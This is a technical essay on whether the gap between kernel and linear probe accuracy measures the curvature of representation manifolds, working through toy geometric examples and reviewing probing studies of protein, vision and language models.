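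The same semicircle can also be divided into four equal arcs labelled A, B, A, B. A straight line crosses a semicircle at most twice, so the linear classifier's prediction can change at most twice along the curve. It would have to change three times to get at least one point right in each arc, so every line gets at least one whole arc wrong, and the best linear accuracy is 75%. An RBF classifier with a gamma high enough to separate neighbouring arcs gets close to 100%, so the gap is about 25 points. The manifold curvature is the same as before because the curve has not changed.

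We can also keep the labels and straighten the semicircle into a segment. A linear classifier can change its prediction only once along a segment. The table gives the ideal gap, in points, for three ways of labelling equal parts of the curve.

| Labels along the curve | Straight segment | Semicircle |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, A | 33 | 0 |
| A, B, A, B | 25 | 25 |

The bend makes no difference for two of the labellings, but it removes the gap for A, B, A because a horizontal line can separate the top third of the semicircle from the rest.

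Other bends create a gap. Suppose we wind the segment with labels A, B into a coil of two turns, with half of the data in class A on an inner circle of radius 1 and the other half in class B on an outer circle of radius 2. The best line is tangent to the inner circle. It correctly classifies all of class A and a third of class B, which is two thirds of the data. The kernel classifier still classifies all of the data correctly, so the gap rises from 0 to 33 points.

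The three-point line, with class 1 at x = 0 and class 0 at −2 and +2, had a gap of 25 points because the linear classifier lacked the feature x². If the network bends the line into the parabola (x, x²), the linear classifier has that feature and the gap falls to 0. But the manifold's curvature rises from 0 to between 0.03 at the outer points and 2 at the lowest point.

The ideal gap hardly depends on how sharply the line bends. On the curve (x, a·x²), it is 0 for every positive a and 25 percentage points at a = 0. With a fitted SVM, the gap changes more gradually. At a = 0.01, the classes differ by only 0.04 in the second coordinate, so separating them with a full margin requires a weight of 50, which makes the term ½‖w‖² in the SVM's objective 1,250. If C is small or there are few examples, misclassifying some of them gives a lower objective value.

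Bending a curve into more dimensions lets a linear classifier's boundary cross it more times. A plane can cross the curve (x, x², x³) three times, which is enough to separate consecutive segments labeled A, B, A, B. With d powers of x, a hyperplane can cross the curve up to d times. Strong manifold curvature of this kind therefore tends to lower the gap.

### Four flat clusters

The gap can also be large when the manifold has no curvature. For example, suppose four equally large clusters lie in a plane, centred at (2, 2), (−2, −2), (2, −2) and (−2, 2), with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The first two belong to class A and the other two to class B. This is the XOR pattern, in which the class depends on whether the two coordinates have the same sign.

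The best possible classifier predicts A wherever the signs agree. Its boundary consists of the two axes, so even the boundary is made of straight pieces. A point gets the right label if noise flips the sign of neither coordinate or of both, and noise flips any one sign with probability 0.023. The best possible accuracy is therefore

0.977² + 0.023² ≈ 0.956.

A single line does best when it cuts off one cluster at a corner. The best such line runs diagonally at a distance of 1.66 from the origin and classifies 69.5% of examples correctly, so the ideal gap is 26 percentage points.

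Training a linear SVM does not produce that line. Each class is symmetric about the origin, because a half-turn of the plane swaps the two clusters within each class. Weights w and −w therefore have the same expected loss. The SVM's loss is convex, so it is no higher at their midpoint, w = 0, and the term ½‖w‖² is smallest there. With very large samples, the weights shrink to zero, so the SVM puts every point into one class and gets 50% accuracy. In smaller samples, chance imbalances push the weights in an arbitrary direction, and the accuracy varies around 50%. Logistic regression has the same problem because its loss is also convex.

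The measured gap is then about 46 points instead of 26. In general,

measured gap = ideal gap + (best hyperplane − fitted linear classifier) − (best possible − fitted kernel classifier),

with accuracies in the brackets. On the XOR clusters the first bracket adds almost 20 points, and more data would not remove them. They come from the training loss, which is a stand-in for the error rate and here a poor one.

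### From a probe's gain to a curved manifold

*The Geometric Alignment Tax* (Raju, 2026) examines whether models of proteins and DNA preserve the geometry of what they model. It states an explicit rule for inferring a curved surface from a probe's gain. One experiment tests whether a protein's representation reveals its species. Raju took 200 proteins from E. coli and 200 from humans, kept the first 50 amino acids of each, and padded them with random amino acids to a total length of 100 to 800. The probes received the model's representations averaged over the 50 real positions.

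Raju used logistic regression as the linear probe and two small neural networks, with two and three hidden layers, instead of a kernel classifier. Raju reasons that if the networks do much better than the linear probe, the information exists but is "encoded on a curved manifold", and that if every probe is at chance, the information is absent. The table gives the accuracies for OpenFold, which predicts protein structures, and ProtMamba, a language model for proteins. At each length, it shows the better of the two networks.

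| Total length | OpenFold, linear | OpenFold, network | ProtMamba, linear | ProtMamba, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.843 | 0.863 | 0.498 | 0.505 |
| 200 | 0.820 | 0.835 | 0.495 | 0.505 |
| 400 | 0.780 | 0.833 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 800 | 0.773 | 0.750 | 0.498 | 0.500 |

Raju concludes that OpenFold encodes the species linearly and that ProtMamba's representations do not contain it, and so does not call either model "curved". The rule still depends on the fourth premise, that a nonlinear probe can outperform a linear one only where the manifold bends. The XOR clusters are a counterexample because they lie in a flat plane, yet a small neural network would beat a linear probe on them by more than 40 points. The rule would wrongly imply that the manifold is curved. Points on a parabola would lead to the opposite mistake, because the linear probe would do as well as the network and the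 rule would imply a linear encoding.

The OpenFold figures are also hard to interpret as amounts of bending. As length increases, the gap goes from 2.0 points to 1.5, 5.3 and −2.3, but an amount of bending cannot be negative. The largest gap is about 21 of the 400 proteins. It is significant at the 5% level by McNemar's test if the two probes disagreed on at most about 115 proteins, which is quite possible, but it is also the largest of eight comparisons (two networks at four lengths). Raju found no significant difference between the rates at which the linear probe and the network declined with length.

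### Perfect linear decoding from a bent surface

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) show in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe's success does not imply that the representation is flat, even for the property being probed.

They work with the *latents* of an input, meaning the quantities that generated it, such as the positions of the objects in a drawing. Forward R² measures how well a linear fit predicts the latents from the features, which is what an ordinary linear probe does. Reverse R² measures how well a linear fit predicts the features from the latents. It is the share of the features' total variance that is linear in the latents:

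reverse R² = variance linear in the latents / total variance of the features.

If a network lays the latents out on a flat sheet and its features contain little else, both scores are close to 1. If the sheet bends, the forward score can stay at 1 while the reverse score drops. On the parabola above, the only latent is x, and the first feature is also x, so the forward R² is 1. The first feature has a variance of 2. The second feature, x², has a variance of 4 and is uncorrelated with x, so the reverse R² is 2/(2 + 4), or 0.33.

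Kutluozen and colleagues also explain why linear decoding is so easy to obtain. Any sufficiently smooth function of the input is a weighted average over a large family of random features, such as cosine waves of random frequency and phase. If a network's features are d random draws from this family, the same average over those draws approximates the function, with an expected squared error that falls in proportion to 1/d. With enough features, a linear probe can therefore read out nearly any smooth property, even from an untrained network. Whether real networks are wide enough for this to matter is an empirical question.

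To get a first answer, they built a simulation in which they knew everything about the data. They drew pairs of numbers at random from a square and turned each pair into 256 fixed random cosine features. They fed these into small neural networks, each with a hidden layer and an output layer of equal width. They left some networks at their random initial weights and trained the others to make the two original numbers linearly readable from the output, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

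In the random networks, the forward R² rose with width and was close to 1 from a width of about 100. At a width of 1,024, all three kinds of network had a perfect forward R². They differed on the reverse R² and on a harder test in which the linear probe was trained on points near the centre of the square and tested on points further out.

| Network of width 1,024 | Forward R² | Reverse R² | R² further out |
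|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.00 | about 0.2 | 0.89 |
| Trained, no weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

To show the difference, Kutluozen and colleagues plotted the two decoded numbers on the horizontal axes and the strongest direction that the probe ignores on the vertical axis. The plot was a flat plane for the network trained with weight decay and a saddle for the random network. The random network's features depend only on the two numbers, so whatever lowers its reverse R² must be nonlinear in them.

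Weight decay had been expected to flatten the sheet. Reading a number out of a direction with little variance requires large weights, so penalizing them pushes the two numbers into the directions where the features vary most. The top two directions carried 99.6% of the variance in the network with weight decay, compared with about 25% in the random network.

The simulation has no kernel probe, but none could improve on a forward R² of 1.00, so the kernel-linear gap would be zero on both the saddle and the plane. The bend does matter, because the linear probe on the random network lost accuracy outside its training region. A gap computed on held-out examples from that same region would not show this loss.

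### The same tests on image networks

Kutluozen and colleagues then turned to vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of small patches. They drew 20,000 scenes with four people and two animals, half in an underwater style and half in a western style, and tried to recover 12 position coordinates. A linear probe on DINOv3-B/16, which learned from images without labels, recovered them with a mean R² of 0.88. A probe on an untrained copy reached 0.33, or 0.66 after they tuned its penalty on large weights.

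The reverse R² was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the untrained one. These values have a ceiling, because 12 latents can explain at most the variance in the features' 12 strongest directions. In the underwater scenes, those directions held 61% of the variance. The trained network's reverse R² there was 0.21, about 35% of the attainable maximum, while the untrained copy reached 5% of it. Linear probes also partly transferred from one drawing style to the other. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 with the trained network, and from 0.51 to 0.23 with the untrained one.

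All six trained vision transformers had a higher reverse R² on these scenes than their untrained copies. Within the DINOv3 family, the largest model had a higher forward R² than the smallest (0.91 versus 0.86) but a lower reverse R² (0.17 versus 0.26). On photographs of faces, the trained networks reached 28% to 36% of the attainable share, and the untrained ones reached 7% to 11%.

The results differed on two standard collections of synthetic images, dSprites and MPI3D. Training raised the forward R² from 0.16 to 0.42 on dSprites and from 0.61 to 0.85 on MPI3D, but lowered the reverse R² on both. The untrained networks' features varied in only a few directions on these datasets, which makes a high reverse R² easier to reach. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that trained encoders lie between a flat map of the latents and a rich random expansion of the input.

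The reverse R² doesn't show how much of this is due to curvature, because unrelated content lowers it too. The people in the drawings also differ in skin colour and in the direction they face, and any variance in a network's representation that comes from those differences lowers the reverse R² for the positions, even if every surface involved is flat. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores are linear and that a property faithfully encoded along a curve also scores low. To tell the two causes apart, they suggest additional checks with kernel principal components or estimates of the manifold's dimension.

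### Estimating manifold curvature directly

Direct estimates of manifold curvature need no labels. Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, estimated curvature layer by layer in image classifiers. Their method needed many points close together, which ordinary data sets lack, so they made 1,024 near-copies of each image by removing different combinations of its ten faintest components. Running these near-copies through the network gave a small patch of the manifold at every layer.

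They fitted a tangent plane to each patch and then a quadratic function for the height of the surface above the plane. For a curve, this is

height ≈ ½ · κ · s²,

where s is the distance along the tangent and κ the curvature. A surface of more dimensions has a whole matrix of second derivatives in place of κ, and its eigenvalues are the *principal curvatures*. Kaufman and Azencot averaged their absolute values. They checked the method on spheres and ellipsoids, where the right answer is known.

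In a ResNet-18 trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, the average curvature was 0.00016 for the input images. It rose steeply at the first layers, stayed nearly level through most of the network and then jumped to 3.0 at the output. Twelve networks, covering two design families and two data sets, followed the same pattern. Those with a larger final jump relative to their average curvature tended to be more accurate. In untrained VGG networks, the curvature fell to almost zero in the later layers.

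These results are hard to reconcile with the gap as a measure of manifold curvature. At the output, the network chooses a class by comparing ten numbers, and the boundary between any two classes there is flat. Alain and Bengio also found that linear probes improved with depth in a related network. The manifold was thus most curved at the layer where a linear classifier works best and a kernel can improve on it least. Kaufman and Azencot suggest that images of the same class gather in highly curved peaks, which makes the classes easier to separate. They also mention earlier work on networks with random weights, in which the decision boundary became flatter with depth while the data manifold became more curved.

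Their estimates reveal little about how the surface bends when an object turns or moves, because the near-copies differ from the original only in faint detail. Curvature also depends on scale. If all of a layer's features double, a circle of radius 1 becomes a circle of radius 2 and its curvature halves, so some of the difference in curvature between layers may come from scale. The kernel-linear gap doesn't change when all features double, provided the researcher retunes C and gamma, so it can't measure curvature in this sense.

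### Two language-model studies that seem to disagree

Two 2026 studies of language models reached apparently opposite conclusions. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) examined six models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, using about 1,800 representations of words in context at each layer. Mabrok fitted a flat subspace to each representation's nearest neighbours and measured the share of their variance that lay outside it. The share was on the order of 0.00001 at every layer. Mabrok takes this as evidence of a smooth manifold that its tangent planes approximate well.

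In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) instead found that distances were strongly distorted, and concluded that the representation space is not linear. They trained several autoencoders, networks that compress a representation into a short code and then reconstruct it with a decoder. For 500 random pairs of representations per concept, they found the shortest path between the two codes, measuring its length by how far the decoder's output moves along it. They divided that length by the straight-line distance between the codes. Many of the ratios were far above 1, and they differed between concepts such as power-seeking and wealth-seeking.

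The studies used different models and different texts, but both findings could be true of the same surface. On a short arc of the semicircle that extends a distance s to either side of the arc's midpoint, about s²/15 of the variance lies outside the best-fitting line. For s = 0.012 this is about 0.00001, the size that Mabrok found. Yet the whole semicircle is π/2, or about 1.57, times as long as the straight line between its ends. Any smooth surface looks flat from close enough, so a tiny local residual does not rule out a large bend overall.

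A residual may be small even if the surface is not smooth. Mabrok estimates that the manifolds have at most about 20 dimensions. Any 21 points lie exactly on some flat 20-dimensional subspace, so a low residual is evidence about shape only if the neighbourhood contains many more than 21 points.

The ratio used by Raval and colleagues has a different weakness: it compares a length in the space of representations with a distance in the space of codes. If a decoder multiplies every code by 5, the representations lie on a flat surface and the ratio is 5. If the code for a point on the semicircle is its position along the curve, the ratio is 1 for every pair of points, however much the curve bends. The method also lengthens paths through regions where the decoders disagree, which they tend to do where data are sparse. High ratios can therefore reflect bending, stretching or a lack of data.

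An artificial test gives the ratio some support. Raval and colleagues placed two classes on separate patches of a sphere in a 512-dimensional space. As they shrank the sphere, increasing its curvature, the ratio rose. They also compared linear steering with their own method, which uses a polynomial kernel to move points from one class towards the other along a curved path. On the most strongly curved spheres, points steered by the kernel method strayed about a third as far from the surface as points steered linearly.

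The kernel-linear gap would not help predict that advantage. If the two patches are round caps that do not overlap, a flat plane can separate them whatever the sphere's size. Apart from a little noise, both classifiers would be right every time and the gap would stay at zero, even as straight-line steering moved the points further and further off the surface.

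## What a zero or negative gap shows

A kernel-linear gap near zero has at least four possible explanations, and only the first concerns how the network stores the property.

1. The property really is linear in the features, so no bent boundary beats a flat one.
2. Both classifiers score so close to the maximum that neither can be much better than the other.
3. The features have so many dimensions that a hyperplane can separate almost any set of points, whatever their labels.
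4. The best boundary bends, but the kernel classifier cannot learn the bend from the examples available.

An RBF machine can copy a linear one, so a negative gap suggests poor tuning or sampling noise. It leaves open the same four explanations as a zero gap.

### A property that is linear in the features

A linear classifier that is often wrong can still be the best classifier possible. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* works out such a case exactly. Its probes classify sentences by which of two demographic groups they mention, but only a fraction α of the sentences mention either group. The rest are neutral and labeled at random.

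The model assumes that the representations form three clusters with the same spread. Two hold the sentences that mention a group, with their centres a distance s apart, measured in standard deviations within a cluster. The neutral sentences lie halfway between them. The AUC compares a random positive example with a random negative one, so we can work it out by cases. Both examples mention a group with probability α², exactly one does with probability 2α(1 − α), and neither does with probability (1 − α)², in which case the ranking is a coin toss. The best AUC is therefore

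α²·Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α)·Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The paper calls this the purity law. If 30% of sentences mention a group and the clusters are far apart, both values of Φ are close to 1 and the best AUC is 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245 = 0.755.

No kernel can beat this number, because the odds of a positive label at any point depend only on its position along the line through the cluster centres and rise steadily in one direction. Ranking the examples by a linear score is therefore optimal. The proof assumes that the neutral cluster lies at the midpoint, and small nonlinear gains are possible when it is off-centre. In the language models studied in the paper, it was off-centre by less than half the distance between a group's centre and the midpoint in most cases, and by less than the full distance in 22 of 24.

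On simulated clusters with 2,000 test points, an RBF SVM scored at least 0.005 below the law's limit in all 12 combinations of s and α. The linear probe exceeded the limit by up to 0.016, which is within sampling noise. The law also held on representations of gender, race, religion and age from six language models (four sizes of GPT-2, BERT and Qwen2.5-7B). At α = 0.3, with 300 sentences, the linear probes had an AUC between 0.67 and 0.73. Most of the shortfall from a perfect score came from the neutral sentences, which any classifier could label correctly only by chance.

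### Scores at the ceiling

When every sentence mentioned a group, the linear probe's AUC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and bias, but the estimated separation s ranged from 8.3 for gender in Qwen2.5-7B to 39.8 for age in the largest GPT-2. The AUC did not reflect this nearly fivefold difference because any separation above about 4 gives an AUC of at least 0.997.

When both classifiers score near 100%, a zero gap correctly shows that a hyperplane can separate these sentences by class. But the gap would also be zero for almost any arrangement that keeps the two classes well apart, including strongly curved ones. Such a result can also be weak evidence of what training did to a representation, because both SVMs scored above 99% on Wheeler and colleagues' untrained network.

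When scores are near their maximum, the gap can also depend on the choice of metric. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, trained probes to tell true answers from false ones in three chat models, with weights compressed to 4 bits to fit on a small graphics card. The nonlinear probe was a small neural network instead of a kernel classifier. One of the four data sets consisted of simple statements about capitals, chemical symbols, authors and planets. The table gives each probe's score at its best layer.

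| Model | AUC, linear | AUC, network | Accuracy, linear | Accuracy, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 93.3% | 98.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.998 | 0.999 | 91.3% | 97.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 96.3% | 99.2% |

The gap in AUC is at most 0.001, while the gap in accuracy is between 2.9 and 6.2 points. The linear scores rank the statements almost perfectly, and a better threshold along the same direction would classify nearly all of them correctly, so the gap in accuracy is not evidence of nonlinearity.

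Making the task harder remedies a ceiling effect, either by using finer classes, as Wheeler and colleagues did when they found their 8-point gap, or by adding less clear-cut examples. Reporting both AUC and accuracy also helps.

### Hyperplanes that separate almost any points

Cover, in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities with Applications in Pattern Recognition* (1965), counted the labellings that a hyperplane can separate. Take N points in d dimensions, in general position, meaning that no d + 1 of them lie on a common hyperplane. There are 2^N ways to divide them into two classes. A hyperplane can produce

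2 · [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

of them, where C(N−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N − 1.

For three points in a plane, the formula gives all 8 labellings. For four points it gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two missing labellings are the XOR pattern and its reverse.

With d features, a hyperplane can separate every labelling of up to d + 1 points and exactly half the labellings of 2(d + 1) points. When d is large, the separable fraction falls abruptly around 2(d + 1). With 4,096 features, the halfway point is 8,194 examples. More than 99.999% of labellings are separable at 7,800 examples, and fewer than 0.001% at 8,600. A probing study with a few thousand examples and this many features would therefore find that random labels are linearly separable too.

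Real labels are easier to separate than random ones, so separability is common in practice. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested for it in six text data sets, on topics such as sentiment, sarcasm and hate speech, at 28 layers each. They trained linear SVMs with penalties C of 10⁴, 10⁶ and 10⁸ and called a layer separable if any of the three made no training errors. By this criterion, 152 of the 168 pairs of layer and data set were separable. A perceptron, which adjusts a hyperplane after each mistake, reached zero errors in 144.

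Many of the SVM fits stopped before they had converged, so Gao and colleagues treat the count as a diagnostic rather than proof. If the count of 152 is wrong, it is probably too low, because a hyperplane that makes no errors proves separability even if the fit had not converged, but a failed fit does not rule separability out.

Perfect separation of the training points is weak evidence of accuracy on new ones. The hate-speech data were separable at 26 of 28 layers, but Gao and colleagues' tuned linear probe classified only 74% to 79% of held-out examples correctly at the best layer of each of six models. CounterFact, a collection of true and false statements, was separable at only 22 layers, yet held-out accuracy was higher, at 80% to 91%. When many hyperplanes fit the training data perfectly, the penalty on large weights determines which one the classifier uses. For hate speech in Qwen2.5-32B,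 tuning that penalty raised the average accuracy across layers from 66.3% to 74.0%.

Held-out scores guard against this, but Cover's result can still affect the gap when the test examples are too similar to the training examples. This probably happened in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*. Its dataset has 160 neutral sentences about 16 occupations, each labelled by whether men or women dominate the occupation. A linear probe reached a held-out AUC of 1.000 in all six models, and the paper concludes that the representations encode the stereotype linearly.

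The folds kept together sentences that shared both an occupation and a sentence frame, but each occupation appeared in five frames, so a probe could learn the 16 occupations from some frames and recognise them in others. Sixteen points in 768 or more dimensions are separable under any labelling, so an arbitrary division of the occupations into two groups might have scored just as well. A control task with such a division would test this. The paper's better evidence for the stereotype comes from a probe trained only on sentences with words like "man" and "woman", which ranked the neutral sentences by stereotype with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87.

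High dimension can also produce a zero gap on entirely new examples, because a linear classifier can read nearly any smooth property from a wide enough layer, as in Kutluozen and colleagues' random networks. The property is then linear in the features, but the network did not have to learn anything to make it linear.

### Why RBF kernels act almost linearly in high dimensions

A kernel classifier can represent very complex boundaries but may not be able to learn them. In high dimensions, an RBF kernel needs an enormous number of examples to learn anything beyond a linear rule.

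In the earlier calculation for the default gamma, the exponent of the kernel averaged −2. To see how little it varies, take d = 4,096 independent, normally distributed features with variance 1. For two random points x and z, each feature contributes (xⱼ − zⱼ)² to the squared distance, with a variance of 8. The whole squared distance therefore has a standard deviation of √(8d). Gamma is 1/d here, so the exponent has a standard deviation of

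√(8d)/d = √(8/4,096) ≈ 0.044.

Every pair of distinct points therefore has a similarity close to e⁻² ≈ 0.135, varying by about 4%. No point has the near neighbours that an RBF classifier would need to bend its boundary around a local group.

The small variation that remains is almost entirely linear. Squared lengths in such a space are all close to d, so we can write the similarity as

k(x, z) ≈ e⁻² · exp(2t) = e⁻² · (1 + 2t + 2t² + …), with t = (x·z)/d.

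t has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 1/64. The standard deviation of the linear term 2t is therefore 0.031, about 45 times that of the quadratic term 2t², which is 0.0007. The linear term's variance is d/2 = 2,048 times the quadratic term's.

Here gamma has its usual value rather than a very small one, and the kernel is nearly linear because all the distances are nearly the same. A larger gamma doesn't solve the problem. At ten times the default, the quadratic term is a larger share of the variation, but the typical similarity between two different points falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁹, so the classifier mostly memorises the training labels.

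El Karoui proved a general version of this result in *The Spectrum of Kernel Random Matrices* (2010). When the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow in proportion, the table of similarities between all training points approaches that of a linear kernel, except for a constant added to each point's similarity with itself and some terms that depend on the lengths of the vectors. The constant works like an extra penalty on large weights.

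A general quadratic rule on 4,096 features has about 8.4 million coefficients, one for each square and each product of two features. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2020) showed that kernel ridge regression needs about that order of data when the features are nearly isotropic, with similar variance in every direction. Learning a polynomial of degree ℓ in d such features takes on the order of d^ℓ examples, and for d = 4,096, d² is about 17 million. With far more than d examples but far fewer than d², the kernel method learns the linear part of the rule and misses the rest completely.

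The requirement falls when a few directions carry most of the variance. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed features with d₀ strong directions, each with r² times the variance of the others, and a rule that depends only on the strong ones. The number that matters is then the effective dimension,

d_eff = max(d₀, d/r²),

and a quadratic rule takes on the order of d_eff² examples. With 4,096 features and 16 strong directions, the table shows how much this changes.

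| Variance ratio r² | Effective dimension | Examples for a quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 | about 17 million |
| 16 | 256 | about 66,000 |
| 256 | 16 | about 260 |

These are orders of magnitude, because the theorem leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. A kernel classifier's chance of finding the same quadratic rule can range from good to nil, depending on the variance of directions unrelated to the rule.

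Ghorbani and colleagues illustrated this with 60,000 small pictures of clothing. A two-layer neural network and several kernel methods had similar accuracy on the original pictures. They then added noise to the fine detail of both the training and the test pictures, which spread the variance over more directions. The accuracy of the kernel methods fell quickly, and the network was much more accurate than they were. A trained network can learn which directions matter, but an RBF kernel weights each direction according to its variance.

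Donhauser, Wu and Yang extended the pessimistic side of this result in *How Rotational Invariance of Common Kernels Prevents Generalization in High Dimensions* (2021). They found that RBF and other common kernels favour low-degree polynomials when the effective dimension is high. They also proved a lower bound on the error that holds for a wide range of data distributions and kernel widths, so tuning gamma cannot replace more data or a lower effective dimension.

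### A ceiling set by chords

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* also asks how much a linear probe loses when the representations lie on a curved surface, and whether a kernel can recover the loss. Suppose two classes are centred at points on a sphere of radius R, a distance r apart along the surface. A linear probe works with positions in the surrounding space, where the straight line between the centres, the chord, has length

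c = 2R · sin(r/(2R)).

The chord is never longer than r, and never longer than the sphere's diameter 2R. If the scatter within each class is small compared with the sphere, the best linear AUC is approximately

Φ(c / (√2 · σ_w)),

where σ_w is the standard deviation of each class along the chord. However far apart the classes are on the surface, the linear AUC therefore cannot exceed Φ(√2·R/σ_w), apart from a small error of approximation. The paper writes this ceiling in terms of the curvature κ = 1/R².

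For example, if R and σ_w are both 0.5, the ceiling is Φ(1.41) = 0.92. Two classes 1.5 apart on a flat surface with the same scatter would give 0.98. One might expect a kernel classifier, which can follow the surface, to recover the missing 0.06. The kernel-linear gap would then measure curvature after all.

The paper's simulations added noise in all directions of the surrounding space and compared a linear probe, an RBF SVM and a small neural network. In every setting where the flat prediction was more than 0.02 above the chord prediction, the two nonlinear probes did no better than the linear one. Even an ideal classifier, which knew the true sphere and measured exact distances along it, came within 0.002 of the linear probe. With the centres 1.5 apart on a sphere of radius 0.5, the ideal classifier had an AUC of 0.934 and the linear probe 0.933.

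The paper's explanation is that noise comparable in size to the sphere's radius blurs the position along the surface itself, so there is nothing left for a nonlinear probe to recover. It suggests that a kernel could do better if the scatter were confined to the surface. But its own formula implies that there would then be no loss to recover. The scatter along the chord is

σ_w² = σ² + τ² · cos²(r/(2R)),

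where σ is the noise in all directions and τ the scatter along the surface. When σ = 0, the ratio c/σ_w becomes 2R·tan(r/(2R))/τ. This is never smaller than r/τ, the value for a flat surface, because the tangent of an angle is at least as large as the angle.

A kernel classifier should also be no more accurate than a linear one when a flat boundary is enough, as it is for Raval and colleagues' two patches on a sphere. A point on a sphere is closer to one centre along the surface exactly when it is closer in a straight line, so if the classes are equally common and equally scattered, the best boundary is the plane midway between the centres. The simulations don't show how well a kernel does when the labels require a curved boundary, as when the classes are two turns of a coil.

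### Seventy-two comparisons with 300 sentences

In the paper's 72 comparisons on real representations, the RBF SVM's median AUC was 0.068 below the linear probe's, and the SVM never beat the linear probe by more than 0.005. The small neural network came closer, with a median difference of −0.015, and beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in four settings. Three of these were on BERT, whose linear probes fell furthest short of the purity law, and the largest gain was 0.035. The linear probe did significantly better than chance in 69 settings, the network in 53 and the SVM in 46.

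The paper's explanation, variance, is plausible given the sample size and the number of features. Of the 300 sentences, 30, 90 or 300 mentioned a group, depending on α, and the representations had between 768 and 3,584 features. If a representation's variance were spread evenly over 768 features, learning a general quadratic rule would take on the order of 590,000 examples.

However, part of the loss may come from the SVM's settings, C = 1 and the default gamma, which the researchers did not tune. By the expansion above, the linear part of an RBF kernel on 768 isotropic features is 2·e⁻²/768 ≈ 0.00035 times the ordinary dot product. An RBF SVM with C = 1 therefore behaves roughly like a linear SVM with C = 0.00035, which allows many training errors in exchange for a wide margin. The linear probe, a logistic regression with C = 1, could fit the data much more closely. This is only a rough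 guide because real representations are not isotropic, but the SVM may have underfit the data rather than overfit it. A search over C would have distinguished between the two.

The comparison also left little room for a positive result. In the 24 settings where every sentence mentioned a group, linear probes already scored as high as possible. At α = 0.3, the purity law limits AUC to 0.755, and the linear probes had reached at least 0.67, so no classifier could have gained much more than 0.08. A hyperplane separates the groups perfectly when every sentence mentions one, so the property is known to be linear in these representations. The experiment shows that an untuned kernel classifier is a poor choice for detecting a linear signal in 300 sentences, but it did not test how a kernel would do on a property that a network stores nonlinearly.

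It's also unclear how far 300 sentences fell short. The paper estimated that sentences that mention a group lie near surfaces of four to seven dimensions. A few dozen examples might be enough for a quadratic rule if the effective dimension were that low, but a six-dimensional surface can bend through hundreds of directions in the surrounding space, and how much data the kernel needs depends on how the variance is spread over those directions.

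### Null results for images, hallucinations and text

*SwordBench* avoids both the ceiling and the neutral sentences. For the image network DINOv2, it reports average AUC over 39 face attributes, such as "smiling" or "bald", and over four artefacts in photographs of skin lesions, such as hairs and rulers. A linear SVM, logistic regression, an RBF SVM and TabPFN all scored 0.88 on the faces and 0.91 on the lesions. These scores leave room for improvement unless the remaining errors come from ambiguous labels. That is possible for the faces, because some attributes, such as "attractive", are matters of judgement.

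Each probe had at most 500 training images per class. On the faces, with another image network, even the linear methods were still improving at that number. The result therefore rules out nonlinear structure that is easy to find in about 1,000 images, but not structure that takes 50,000 to find. The agreement of two very different nonlinear methods makes the result more convincing. The face data set has 162,770 training images, enough for a much larger comparison on the more common attributes.

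Aiersilan's study found a similar result with the three chat models. Across 12 combinations of model and data set, the small neural network's AUC was within 0.01 of the linear probe's, and in 10 of them it was within 0.005. Aiersilan concludes that the models' signal of truthfulness is approximately linear.

Half of the 12 cases are uninformative because both probes had an AUC of at least 0.997. In the other six, on common misconceptions and on claims checked against Wikipedia, the linear probe scored between 0.904 and 0.960, and the differences ranged from −0.002 to +0.010. These cases support a roughly linear signal, but only weakly. Each data set had 400 examples, with 280 for training and 80 for testing. Cover's formula implies that a hyperplane can separate 280 points in 3,584 dimensions under any labelling. The network had to learn about a million weights from the same 280 examples.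 With 80 test examples, an AUC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the test could easily have missed a real difference of 0.01 or 0.02, even allowing for both probes being tested on the same examples.

Gao and colleagues ran a larger comparison, covering every layer of six models on six data sets. Their nonlinear classifier, xRFM, builds on kernel machines that learn which directions of the features to emphasise. At each method's best layer, xRFM averaged 86.37% and the tuned linear probe averaged 86.64%. Averaged over all layers, xRFM scored 81.88% and the linear probe 81.85%.

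This average is near zero because positive and negative gaps on different data sets cancelled out. On Cities, a set of true and false statements about where cities are, xRFM led the linear probe by 1.2 to 3.5 points, averaged over layers, for all six models. At the best layers, both methods scored about 99%, so the difference was at most 0.4 points. On CounterFact, the linear probe led by 0.6 to 2.2 points, averaged over layers.

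Some of the negative gap on CounterFact came from how the data were split. With a random split, the linear probe led by 1.94 points at the best layers. When Gao and colleagues kept all statements about the same subject on one side of the split, the lead fell to 0.01 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.59 to 0.61. The comparison also slightly favoured the linear probe, which was retrained on the training and validation data together before testing, while xRFM used only the training data.

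### Telling the explanations apart

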